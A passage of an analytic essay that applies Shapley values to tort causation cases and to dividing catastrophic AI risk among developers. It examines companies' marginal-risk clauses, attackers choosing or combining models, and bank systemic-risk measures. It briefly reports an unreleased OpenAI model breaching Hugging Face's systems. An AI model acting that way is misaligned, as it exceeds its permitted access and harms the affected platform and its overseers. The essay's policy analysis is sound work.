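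In the bridge case, a train weighing 10 units crosses a bridge that can hold any load below 16. Three people have left weights on it, 6 units from A and 3 each from B and C, and the bridge collapses. A's weight would have been enough without the others, and so would B's and C's together, so no one person's weight was necessary. If the weights are added in a random order, A's brings the bridge down unless it comes last, when B's and C's have already done so. A's Shapley share is therefore two thirds. B's weight brings the bridge down only in the order C, B, A, and C's only in the order B, C, A, so each has a share of one sixth.

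The last case is a salmon pond in which more than 75 units of a chemical are lethal. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each. No firm could have killed the fish alone, and firms 2 and 3 together would have reached only 60 units, so firm 1 was necessary. Its share is two thirds, because it is decisive unless it comes first. Firms 2 and 3 are each decisive only when they come second, right after firm 1, so each has a share of one sixth. Shapley's glove owners divided their dollar in the same proportions, because their game has the same structure.

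| Case | Smallest groups that suffice | Leave-one-out charges (but-for test) | Stand-alone charges | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fires | Either camper | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Paul's car | Any two people | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Bridge | A, or B with C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Pond | Firm 1 with firm 2 or 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

Ferey and Dehez calculate shares for the car and pond cases and get the same shares. They do not calculate shares for the bridge case. At one point they list all three pairs as the minimally sufficient groups for the bridge, which fits Paul's car but not the weights they give for the bridge.

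### Adding and removing actors

The bridge and the pond have the same shares, even though under the but-for test nobody would pay for the bridge and firm 1 would pay for the whole pond. The shares match because reversing the order of arrival turns one case into the other. A is decisive at the bridge unless it arrives last, firm 1 is decisive at the pond unless it arrives first, and a random order is equally likely to put a player first or last.

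Game theorists call such a pair of games duals. The dual of v is

$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S)$$

which is the amount of harm that would disappear if the members of S left the full group. Removing A from the bridge case saves nothing, since B and C would still bring the bridge down. Removing B and C together saves nothing either, because A would still be there. But removing A and either of the others saves the bridge. This is the pattern of the pond, where the harm needs firm 1 and one other firm.

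A game v and its dual v* always have the same Shapley shares, because a player's contribution on leaving a group in v* equals its contribution on joining the corresponding group in v, and every order is as likely as its reverse. But the leave-one-out charge in one game is the stand-alone charge in the other, as the table shows for the bridge and the pond.

Each company's average contribution to the risk is the same whether developers are added one by one to a world with none or removed one by one from the present world. A regulator could therefore use the second method if a company objected that a world with no developers is artificial, though both methods need the risk for every coalition, so this saves no work. The dual of the two fires is a harm that needs both people. The Shapley value therefore splits the damage in half for both perfect substitutes and complements, even though stopping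 one person would prevent none of the harm from the fires and all of the harm that needs both people.

### From a harm to a risk

The legal cases look back at a single harm, whereas a risk budget covers harms that may never happen. Because the Shapley value is additive, we can divide the risk of each possible catastrophe separately and then add up each company's shares. Suppose that 1% of futures contain a catastrophic biological attack that company A's model could guide from start to finish, while B's and C's could each guide half of it. In another 3%, any two of the companies would be enough to cause a loss of control. The first risk is divided as in the bridge case and the second as in the case of Paul's car. A's share is 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 percentage points, and B and C have 0.17 + 1 = 1.17 points each, for a total of 4.

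Ferey and Dehez argue that additivity also suits the Third Restatement, which treats separable harms as separate questions. If polluters destroy two fish farms, each should owe the same total whether a court hears one case or two.

### Null players and unneeded ones

In a footnote, Ferey and Dehez add a fourth person, Smith, to the case of Paul's car. Smith is driving too fast on a distant highway when the car goes over the edge. He acted wrongfully, and the car would have been destroyed without him. The same is true of Able, and the leave-one-out charge is zero for both men.

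Smith and Able differ in how they affect the other combinations. Smith changes nothing in any of the eight groups of the other three, including the empty one, so he is a null player. Able changes the result whenever exactly one of Baker and Charlie is pushing. Adding Smith leaves the other three with a third each, while a fourth person pushing the car would have reduced everyone's share to a quarter.

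Redundant AI developers are in Able's position. A company that says "the risk would be the same without us" is describing only the coalition that contains all its rivals. Its share is zero only if its absence would make no difference to any coalition. In the biological example above, each of the three companies could correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not prevent the attack, but none of them is in Smith's position.

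A company could therefore support a claim to a zero share with a test showing that its model cannot help with any step of an attack, since that bears directly on whether the company is a null player. The claim is not supported by the comparisons companies make with competitors, which show that a rival's model helps just as much. Such a comparison may even weaken the claim, because it confirms that the company's own model would help if the rival's were absent.

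Whether someone is a null player can also depend on who else is in the game. In one of Green's examples, a worker needs 100 units of asbestos exposure to get lung cancer, and 21 defendants have each supplied 5 units. None was necessary, and each has a Shapley share of 1/21. In a variant, one defendant supplied 100 units and another supplied 5. The smaller one is now a null player, although it still supplied 5 units. If a third source supplied 95 units, the 5 units could again bring the total to the 100 needed.

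The smaller defendant's share of zero also depends on treating the other defendant's 100 units as a single block. If a court could combine the 5 units with 95 of those 100, the smaller defendant would be a necessary part of a sufficient set. The Third Restatement leaves open whether courts may do this. Dividing the large dose into twenty players of 5 units each would bring the smaller defendant's share back to 1/21. A regulator would face the same question about a weak model that helps an attacker only when combined with part of what a much stronger model provides.

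### Adding degrees of fault

Two people with the same causal role may deserve different charges if one was reckless and the other only careless. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, allow for this with the weighted Shapley value, which Shapley also introduced in 1953. Where the ordinary value divides each piece of v equally within the group it belongs to, the weighted version divides it in proportion to the members' weights. In the notation of Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, slightly simplified, player i's share is

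$$\phi_i^w(v)=\sum_{R\ni i}\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in R}w_j}\,\Delta_R$$

where Δ_R is the size of the piece that belongs to group R.

In an English example, Mrs Webb, whose leg was vulnerable after childhood polio, fell on the forecourt of Barclays Bank, her employer. The hospital trust treating her gave her negligent advice to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and tried to recover part of it from the trust. In 2001, the Court of Appeal valued the effects of the fall at £53,945 and those of the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the trust responsible for the other 75%.

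The bank alone is responsible for the £53,945. It shares responsibility for the £112,008 with the trust, because the amputation required both the fall and the bad advice. With weights of 25 for the bank and 75 for the trust, the trust pays £84,006 and the bank £81,947, as the court ordered. With equal weights, the trust would have paid £56,004 and the bank £109,949.

The Third Restatement recommends the same two steps in general. The jury first divides the damage by cause as far as it can, then assigns percentages of responsibility for each part it cannot divide further. Ferey and Dehez show that for successive injuries like Mrs Webb's, this procedure gives a weighted Shapley value. They also show that, whatever the weights, no group pays less than the damage it would have caused alone or more than the damage it added.

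For an AI developer, the weight could reflect how far the company fell short of reasonable care. Relevant facts might include whether it tested the model before release, whether it kept its published safety commitments, and whether it ignored warnings from its own staff. The weight should not simply measure how dangerous the model is, because v already measures that. Weak safeguards already raise a company's v, so using the weight to increase its share further is justified only if the company is also more to blame than its rivals.

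Fault also affects tort cases through the baseline. In Ferey and Dehez's model, players outside the coalition S still exist but behave properly, whereas the coalition risk function for AI developers removes them. Suppose three companies would create a 1% risk even if they all took reasonable care, and carelessness raises it to 4%. The tort version divides only the extra 3 percentage points, with no share for a company that took reasonable care, while a risk budget has to cover all 4.

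### When more blame lowers the share

Applying these weights to redundant developers can perversely reduce the share of the more blameworthy one. Suppose one of the two campers is three times as blameworthy as the other. The pieces of this game are d for each camper alone and −d for the two together. The more blameworthy camper takes three quarters of the negative piece and so pays a quarter of the damage. In the earlier example where A poses a 2% risk alone, B 4% and both together 5%, tripling A's weight reduces its share from 1.5 to 1.25 percentage points.

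Dehez notes that a larger weight guarantees a larger share only in convex games, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Successive injuries produce convex games, but overlapping risks do not. In their article on successive injuries, Ferey and Dehez point out that no division of the damage from the two fires satisfies both of their limits, since each camper would have to pay at least the full damage. They give the ordinary Shapley value of one half each and do not apply the fault weights.

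One repair is to apply the weights as players leave rather than as they join. *On weighted Shapley values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) identifies two dual families of weighted values, one suited to sharing revenue and the other to allocating costs. Under the cost version, the more blameworthy camper pays three quarters of the damage. *Allocation of fixed costs* (Dehez, 2011) supports this choice by showing that the cost version is the only rule that divides additional fixed costs fairly, meaning that only the players concerned pay, in proportion to their weights. The burned lodge is like a fixed cost, because the full damage arises as soon as either camper is careless.

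However, the cost version goes wrong in Mrs Webb's case, where it would charge the trust only £28,002 although the court thought the trust was mainly responsible for the amputation. Adding and removing players are therefore no longer equivalent once the weights are unequal, and a regulator would have to choose a version based on whether the developers' risks overlap or reinforce each other.

*A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (Haeringer, 1998) avoids the choice by inverting the weights for negative pieces only. That leaves the court's result for Mrs Webb unchanged and makes the more blameworthy camper pay three quarters. In the example of A and B, tripling A's weight now raises its share to 1.75 points. But the method satisfies only a weaker form of additivity, and it can assign a player a negative share even when no player reduces the total. In one of the paper's examples, three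 players with weights of 1, 2 and 3 divide 12 units, and the first gets about −1.05. A regulator that assigned a developer a negative share would be crediting it for being part of a dangerous industry, which would be hard to explain to the public.

### What a critic would answer

Some lawyers would reject any attempt to measure how much each cause contributed to a harm. Ferey and Dehez quote the French jurist Boris Starck, who wrote in 1970 that there is no conceivable criterion for measuring the causal influence of several factors behind one harm. They also quote David Fischer, who doubts that any mechanical test will resolve the hard cases. The Third Restatement criticises an older test for assuming that someone can evaluate how strong a cause was.

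A critic could add that a Shapley share measures how often someone would have been decisive in imaginary sequences, not how much they physically contributed. A supplied half of the extra weight on the bridge but has a share of two thirds. Ferey and Dehez describe a stranger variation on Paul's car, in which a force of 10 in either direction will destroy it. A pushes with a force of 5, B pushes with 20, and C pulls the other way with 15. B and C alone would have left a net force of 5, and A's push raises it to 10. The formula gives each of them a third, although B pushed four times as hard as A.

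Still, someone has to divide the damages. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect everything from one wrongdoer, who can then claim contributions from the others, and a court needs numbers to settle those claims. Equal division is also a numerical judgement. The Principles of European Tort Law presume equal shares when several activities probably contributed and none of them caused the whole damage. That would seem to charge firm 1 no more than firm 2 or firm 3 for the pond, even though the fish would have survived without firm 1. Ferey and Dehez present the Shapley value as a benchmark and leave room for other rules, which seems to me about as much as the argument can support.

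The complaint about physical contribution is also weaker when the breaking point is unknown, as it is for AI. If the bridge were equally likely to fail at any extra load up to the 12 units placed on it, each group would add risk in proportion to its weight, and the shares would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The critic has a stronger objection about timing. The Third Restatement's rule for multiple sufficient causes applies only to causes in operation when the harm occurs, and the European principles similarly require that each activity would have caused the damage at the same time. If one fire reaches the lodge an hour after the other has burned it down, most people would say the late fire destroyed nothing. But v is the same whether the fires merge or arrive an hour apart, so the Shapley value assigns the late camper half of the loss. The objection hardly matters before a catastrophe, because nobody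 knows which developer's system would be involved. Afterwards, investigators might know exactly which model an attacker used, and a rival whose model the attacker never used would have good reason to refuse a share of the damages.

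## One weakly safeguarded model among better-guarded rivals

Several AI companies have put a version of the replaceability objection into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will test and restrict dangerous models. Most of these provisions let a company relax its safeguards once a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without proper protection. The developers in this situation are not interchangeable, and the Shapley value handles it only partly well. It assigns a company a larger share of the risk for lowering its safeguards, even when the total risk stays the same, but it also reduces the share of the company that had weak safeguards first.

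### What the companies allow themselves

The provisions are fairly new. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The broader clause in Anthropic's May 2025 policy was added in October 2024. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not include such a provision in their first frameworks, but each added one in 2025.

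OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards for a type of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. In routine decisions about whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds.

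In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it might adjust the security around a model if publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security. Meta's criterion for a critical model is the but-for test from tort law.

All of these provisions compare the actual world with one in which a single company acts differently and everyone else carries on as before. Meta's criterion is a yes-or-no version of the leave-one-out charge. In OpenAI's condition, the comparison removes some of the company's safeguards rather than its model. None of the provisions covers how much danger the company's weaker model would add if the careless rival improved or disappeared.

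Anthropic has since dropped its clause. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, since total risk depends on many developers and a company that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

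Anthropic may still justify going ahead partly with the marginal argument, that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it does so when the industry-wide risk is high, its risk report must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and one other officer normally approve the report, but if the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve it.

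Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. Readers of its reports should therefore learn something close to both the stand-alone charge and the leave-one-out charge, without an attempt to reconcile them.

Anthropic's firmest commitments to delay cover two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions before going ahead. In the first situation nobody else poses the same danger, so Anthropic's leave-one-out charge equals its stand-alone charge. The leave-one-out charge is smallest when a rival has a capable and poorly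 protected model, and in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause still appears to be in force. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the clause.

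In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to publish another update before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed its model Astra at that level under the existing framework. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at every stage from training to release, but the company does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 framework by then.

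### An attacker who picks the worst model

The companies' reasoning fits a simple model. Suppose an attacker wants help with a catastrophic attack and always uses the most dangerous AI model available. The risk from any group of developers is then the highest risk that any one of them poses:

$$v(S)=\max_{i\in S} r_i$$

where rᵢ is the stand-alone risk of developer i. Let A's well-protected model pose a risk of 1%, B's 3% and C's 6%. The total is 6%, not 10%, because the attacker gains nothing from A's and B's models once C's is available.

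This is the airport game, which the economists Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen analysed in 1973. Aircraft of different sizes share a runway that has to be long enough for the largest of them. Littlechild and Owen showed that the Shapley value splits the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the aircraft that need it. All the aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, and the largest pays alone for the last.

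Risk divides in the same way. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, there is one in which any of the three models would be enough for the attack, two more in which either B's or C's would be, and three more in which only C's would be. Each group of futures is a small case of perfect substitutes, so the developers who could have caused the catastrophe share it equally. Because the Shapley value is additive, each developer's total is the sum of its portions. If the n developers stand in order from the least to the most dangerous, with r₀ = 0, the share of developer i is

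$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{i}\frac{r_k-r_{k-1}}{n-k+1}$$

Each term is an added amount of risk divided by the number of developers dangerous enough to produce it. A, B and C split the first percentage point equally, B and C split the next 2, and C bears the last 3 alone. The shares are 0.33 points for A, 1.33 for B and 4.33 for C.

The leave-one-out charges for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 3 percentage points. Removing A or B leaves the risk unchanged, while removing C lowers it from 6% to B's 3%. A and B are redundant when C is present, but they aren't null players, because each would create some risk on its own.

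Under the formula, a one-point rise in a company's own risk adds a full point to its share if the company is C, half a point if it is B, and a third of a point if it is A. The incentive to keep good safeguards is therefore weakest for the companies that already have the best ones, but a charge based on leave-one-out would give A and B no incentive at all.

### When a rival copies the worst developer

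Suppose B invokes a marginal-risk clause and lowers its safeguards until its model is as dangerous as C's. An attacker could already get a 6% chance of success from C, so the total stays at 6%, and B can truthfully report that it has not increased the overall risk. A can then lower its own safeguards by the same reasoning.

| Situation | Risks of A, B and C | Total risk | Leave-one-out charges | Shapley shares |
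|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only C is weakly protected | 1%, 3%, 6% | 6% | 0, 0, 3 | 0.33, 1.33, 4.33 |
| B drops to C's level | 1%, 6%, 6% | 6% | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 2.83, 2.83 |
| A drops as well | 6%, 6%, 6% | 6% | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

Once B has copied C, every leave-one-out charge is zero, so the charges no longer account for any of the 6%. C's model would have met Meta's criterion before B copied C, but afterwards neither B's model nor C's would.

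The Shapley value does better on B, whose share rises from 1.33 to 2.83. If B paid in proportion to its share, lowering its safeguards would more than double its payment. But the extra 1.5 points come off C's share, which falls by about a third because a rival copied C, even though C has not made its model any safer. When A also lowers its safeguards, C's share falls again, to 2.

This is consistent with Young's condition that a developer's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. C still adds as much as before when it is the only developer or joins A alone, but it now adds nothing to any group that includes B, where it used to add 3 points. In the earlier example, B became more dangerous but its overlap with A did not change, so A's share stayed the same. Here B's overlap with C grows, so C's contribution shrinks.

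A different sharing rule would not remove the problem. If the shares must add up to the fixed total of 6 points, and A's share stays the same because its position has not changed, every point added to B's share must come off C's. Fault weights could keep C's share at 4.33 by making C bear 4 of the 5 points it now has in common with B, but B's share would then be 1.33, the same as before it lowered its safeguards. A regulator that wants to charge B for copying without rewarding C needs a separate penalty for weakening safeguards, on top of the shares. The payments would then no longer correspond to the total risk, but this matters little if the aim is deterrence.

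If no such penalty exists and companies pay in proportion to their shares, C has a modest but perverse financial incentive to hope that its rivals relax their safeguards. It might lobby against minimum safeguards, or publicise how dangerous its own model is so that others can satisfy the "rigorously confirm" condition, though either would be odd for a company with a reputation to protect.

### What copying costs later

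B's copying of C's model leaves the total at 6% only as long as C's model stays as it is. Before B copied it, C could halve the total by lowering its own model's risk to B's 3%, either by choice or because a regulator forced it to. Afterwards, the same fix does not lower the total, because the attacker can use B's model instead.

Suppose C has a one-in-three chance of reducing its model's risk to 3% within the year. The expected total risk is then 5% if B has kept its safeguards and 6% if B has copied C. Copying C therefore adds one percentage point of risk, although a calculation made at the time of B's decision, with C's conduct held fixed, would have shown no increase. A company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival's lapse should therefore ask how long the lapse is likely to last.

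OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer helps a little. If B moved only to 5%, a complete repair by C would still lower the total, but only by one point. The Shapley shares would be 0.33, 2.33 and 3.33, so B's move would still reduce C's share by one point. GovAI worries that this kind of reasoning lets the least responsible company set the standard for the industry, with one defector causing several others to lower their safeguards at once.

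The calculation also requires B to know how much risk C's model poses. If B believes the risk is 6% when it is really 3%, B's move to 6% doubles the total risk, whereas if B underestimates C's risk, B keeps its safeguards and the total is unaffected.

GovAI gives several reasons to expect the harmful error. A company may have to rely on a rival's published test results, which can overstate what its model can do, and the rival may keep some of its protections secret. Companies find it hard to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without establishing whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

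OpenAI described the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company in that position could not easily meet its own requirement of rigorous confirmation, which may be one of the better safeguards in the clause. The company also decides what counts as a "meaningful" increase. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of these documents, found that developers often use terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and that measuring risk against competitors could allow developers to weaken their standards collectively.

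Charges would also give companies a reason to understate their own risk. If C persuaded the regulator that its model posed only 3%, its share would fall from 4.33 to 1.33, a saving of one point for each point it hid. Its leave-one-out charge would likewise fall from 3 to zero. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a similar problem with voluntary policies. Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly on the grounds that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

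### Attackers who do not find or reach the worst model

The companies' argument is strongest for the highest-risk model, where it depends on the three conditions that GovAI sets out for misuse. The first is that attackers know about the most dangerous model. GovAI notes that attackers who don't might use a better-known model that is less capable of helping, so lowering that model's safeguards would make their attack more likely to succeed.

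Suppose everyone knows of A's and B's models, but the attacker has only a 50% chance of knowing about C's. The total risk is then the average of 6% and 3%, which is 4.5%. If B weakens its safeguards to C's level, the attacker always has a model that poses a 6% risk, so the total rises to 6%. B has then added 1.5 points of risk, contrary to its claim to have added none, even though C's model was already available.

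Each developer's Shapley share is the average of its shares in the two cases, with C counting as a null player when the attacker has not heard of it. B's share rises from 1.92 to 4.17 points. C's falls from 2.17 to 1.42, even though C is the worst developer and the total risk goes up.

GovAI's second condition is that attackers can switch easily to the rival's model. GovAI thinks this is probably true in most cases, but moving from a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers, to an open one that the user has to run can take computing power and technical skill. An attacker may also already be using B's model, in which case weakening its safeguards helps someone who would not have switched.

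At the opposite extreme from the airport game, each attacker can use only one of the three models, and no two attackers succeed in the same future. The total risk is then 1 + 3 + 6 = 10%. Each company's stand-alone charge, leave-one-out charge and Shapley share all equal its own risk, so the choice of method doesn't matter. If B's safeguards weaken to C's level, the total and B's charge both rise by 3 points, and C's charge stays the same.

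The actual risk lies somewhere between the maximum and the sum, depending on the type of harm. GovAI remarks that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. That comparison works because deaths on different airlines add up. Accidents with AI models add up in much the same way, since GovAI expects them to increase with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model. The comparison applies less well to an attacker who needs only one model to succeed, which is the case the companies' clauses fit best.

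### Models that are more dangerous together

The third condition is that an attacker gains nothing by using two models together. GovAI doubts this holds because different models may have complementary strengths, and cites a 2024 paper by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how adversaries can misuse combinations of safe models. One model might do a part of a task that the other does badly or refuses to do.

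Suppose two developers' models each pose a 1% risk alone but 4% together. Whichever developer is counted first adds 1 percentage point and the other adds 3, so each has a Shapley share of 2 points. The leave-one-out method instead assigns each developer 3 points, the amount by which the risk would fall without its model. These add up to 6 points, more than the total risk of 4, as is usual with complements.

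A company that applied leave-one-out reasoning correctly would find that its model adds three times as much risk as it poses alone, so the method is not lenient here. But the company might assume that an attacker would simply pick the worst model. It would then see that a rival's model already poses a 1% risk and conclude that its own adds nothing, when it adds 3 percentage points. Testing its own model alone would not reveal this error. The company would have to test the two models together, and the rival's model may change without notice.

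A company with good safeguards can also matter more than its own model's risk suggests, because its model can be combined with others. In the example with risks of 1%, 3% and 6%, suppose that A's and C's models together pose a risk of 8% instead of 6%, with or without B's. The extra 2 percentage points require both A's and C's models, so each company bears one point. The shares become 1.33 points for A, 1.33 for B and 5.33 for C.

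A now has the same share as B, even though B's model is three times as dangerous by itself and a regulator that tested the models one at a time would rank A's as by far the safest. Withdrawing A's model would remove 2 points of risk, while withdrawing B's would still remove none. A could fairly object that its model became a problem only because C's was so poorly protected. The equal split of the extra 2 points doesn't account for that, or for which of the two companies could prevent the combination more cheaply.

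## Banks and systemic risk: one total, two different Shapley divisions

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors faced a similar problem to a regulator of AI developers. A crisis involves the whole banking system, but a supervisor can only set rules for individual banks. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it expected no material effect on other banks. In September 2008 the US authorities rescued AIG, an insurance conglomerate, because they feared its failure would harm the economy. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009) used these cases to argue that supervisors need a way to measure how much each institution matters to the system, and they proposed the Shapley value.

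Their 2010 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, develops the proposal in detail and shows that two reasonable coalition risk functions can give the same total risk but lead to opposite divisions of it.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

Tarashev and colleagues measure the risk of a banking system in two ways. Value-at-risk is the loss that the system exceeds only with some small probability, which they set at 0.1%. Expected shortfall is the average loss across the worst outcomes, in their case the worst 0.2%. Unlike value-at-risk, expected shortfall accounts for how severe the worst losses get, but it is harder to estimate from real data.

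In their model, the value of bank i's assets depends on a shock M that hits every bank and a shock Zᵢ that hits only that bank:

$$V_i=\rho_i M+\sqrt{1-\rho_i^2}\,Z_i$$

The two shocks are independent and standard normal. The bank defaults if Vᵢ falls below a threshold, and its creditors then lose 55% of what it owes them. The number ρᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures the bank's exposure to the common shock. The assets of two banks with ρ = 0.6 have a correlation of 0.36. No bank's failure causes another's in this model, so banks tend to fail together only because the common shock affects them all.

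### Contribution and participation

An invented example shows where the two coalition risk functions differ. There are a thousand equally likely years. Bank A loses 6 in each of years 1 and 2, and bank B loses 10 in each of years 2 and 3. Neither loses anything in the other 997. Risk is the average loss over the worst two years. The system loses 16 in year 2 and 10 in year 3, so its risk is 13.

One function uses each group's own worst years. A's are years 1 and 2, so A alone has a risk of 6, while B alone has a risk of 10. A therefore adds 6 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, which makes its Shapley share 4.5 and B's 8.5. The other function uses the system's worst years, 2 and 3, for every group. A's average loss over those years is 3 and B's is 10. Each adds that amount whatever the order, so those are their shares. The two divisions differ because year 1 is one of A's worst years,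 but the system's total loss that year is too small to make it one of the system's worst.

In symbols, with L for the loss of a group of banks:

$$v_C(S)=E[L_S\mid S\text{ is in its worst outcomes}]$$

$$v_P(S)=E[L_S\mid N\text{ is in its worst outcomes}]$$

The first function measures a bank's contribution to the risk, and the second measures its participation in crises. The two functions have the same value for the whole system N. Under the second, a given bank adds the same amount to any group it joins, so its stand-alone charge, leave-one-out charge and Shapley share are equal.

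Tarashev and colleagues apply both functions to a system of ten banks, five that each make up 7% of the system and five that each make up 13%. Every bank has a 0.27% probability of default, and the total is the system's value-at-risk. The figures below are each group's percentage of that total.

| Correlation between banks | Function | Five small banks | Five large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (ρ = 0.60) | Contribution | 34.34% | 65.66% |
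| Low (ρ = 0.60) | Participation | 0% | 100% |
| High (ρ = 0.724) | Contribution | 28.15% | 71.85% |
| High (ρ = 0.724) | Participation | 100% | 0% |

The zeros arise because only one combination of bank failures produces each value-at-risk figure. With low correlation, value-at-risk is 14.3 cents for every dollar the system owes, which is the loss when two large banks fail (2 × 13 × 0.55). With high correlation it is 15.4 cents, the loss when four small banks fail (4 × 7 × 0.55). The participation charge therefore moves entirely from the large banks to the small ones, although no bank's size or probability of default has changed.

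Value-at-risk exaggerates the swing because it is one exact loss. The swing would be smaller if creditors' losses varied between defaults, but Tarashev and colleagues report that the two functions still differ in the same way.

The functions can also disagree under expected shortfall. In a second example with four banks of equal size, bank C is the most likely to default but has little exposure to the common shock, while bank D is the least likely to default and has the most exposure. Removing D would lower the system's expected shortfall from 18.4 to 15.3 cents, while removing C would lower it only to 17.6. The contribution function assigns 27% of the risk to D and 20% to C. The participation function assigns 26% to C and 25% to D, because C often fails alone and a single failure is enough to count as a crisis in this system. When every bank's probability of default is doubled, only joint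 failures count as crises, and both functions assign more of the risk to D than to C.

Both divisions satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms, so the axioms do not determine which v to use. A regulator who announced that each company would bear its Shapley share would still have to decide whether five banks should bear all of the risk or none of it.

Tarashev and colleagues choose between the two functions based on the purpose of the division. For insurance against losses in a crisis, the participation function gives the actuarially fair premium, which is the payment that covers expected claims. In the low-correlation system, only the large banks' creditors would claim, so only the large banks should pay. The contribution function suits a supervisor who wants to reduce the risk. Removing the five small banks would halve that system's value-at-risk, even though they take no part in the event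 that defines it.

### Balanced contributions

The earlier example with two developers had the property that each one's presence changed the other's share by the same amount. Game theorists call this balanced contributions. For any two players i and k, it requires

$$\phi_i(N)-\phi_i(N\setminus\{k\})=\phi_k(N)-\phi_k(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The 2009 article by Tarashev and colleagues has a three-player example of the property. A, B and C each produce 4 units alone, A and B together produce 9, A and C 10, B and C 11, and all three 15. Their Shapley shares are 4.5, 5 and 5.5. Without C, A and B would have 4.5 each, so C adds 0.5 to B's share and nothing to A's. Without B, C's share would be 5, so B also adds 0.5 to C's. A and B each lower the other's share by 0.5.

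This property and efficiency together determine the shares. Two players' shares must add up to their joint total and exceed their stand-alone values by equal amounts, and only one pair of shares does both. The shares for three players then follow from the shares for each pair, and so on for larger groups. A regulator could therefore explain the Shapley value to companies without mentioning random orders, by saying that the charges add up to the risk and that any two companies affect each other's charges equally.

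Under participation, adding a bank to a group never changes another bank's charge, because the system's worst outcomes have already fixed that charge. Tarashev and colleagues write that this satisfies the letter of the fairness property but not its spirit, since the charge carries no information about how one bank affects the danger from another.

### Size and similarity

Tarashev and colleagues also prove that, under expected shortfall, for two banks that differ only in size, the ratio of the larger bank's Shapley share to the smaller one's is at least the ratio of their sizes. If a set of failures is bad enough to count as a crisis and includes the small bank but not the large one, replacing the small bank with the large one makes the loss bigger, so the new set is also a crisis. After the reverse replacement, the set might no longer be a crisis. The large bank therefore appears in crises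 at least as often, and loses more each time.

This argument is enough for participation. For contribution, the theorem also requires that a bank's addition to expected shortfall never rise as the group it joins gets larger. The journal version of the work, *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016), kept the result about size.

The effect can be large. In one of their systems, three big banks hold 40% of the total and 25 small banks hold the rest. Each big bank is between five and six times the size of a small one, but its share of the risk is about 18 times as large. If five small banks hold the same 60% instead, a big bank is 11% larger than a small one and its share of the risk is 25% larger. Moving from five small banks to 25 lowers the system's risk slightly, from 9.8 to 9.2 cents, but raises the amount that the big banks bear from about 4.2 to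 6.3 cents, although nothing about them has changed.

The theorem depends on expected shortfall, which takes into account the size of the loss as well as whether it is a crisis. If the coalition risk function gives only the probability of crossing a threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the largest AI developer's share will exceed its proportion of users or computing power. In the earlier legal example, if the weights on the bridge had been 5, 3 and 3, and 6 had been enough to break it, any two would have broken it and all three people would have had equal shares.

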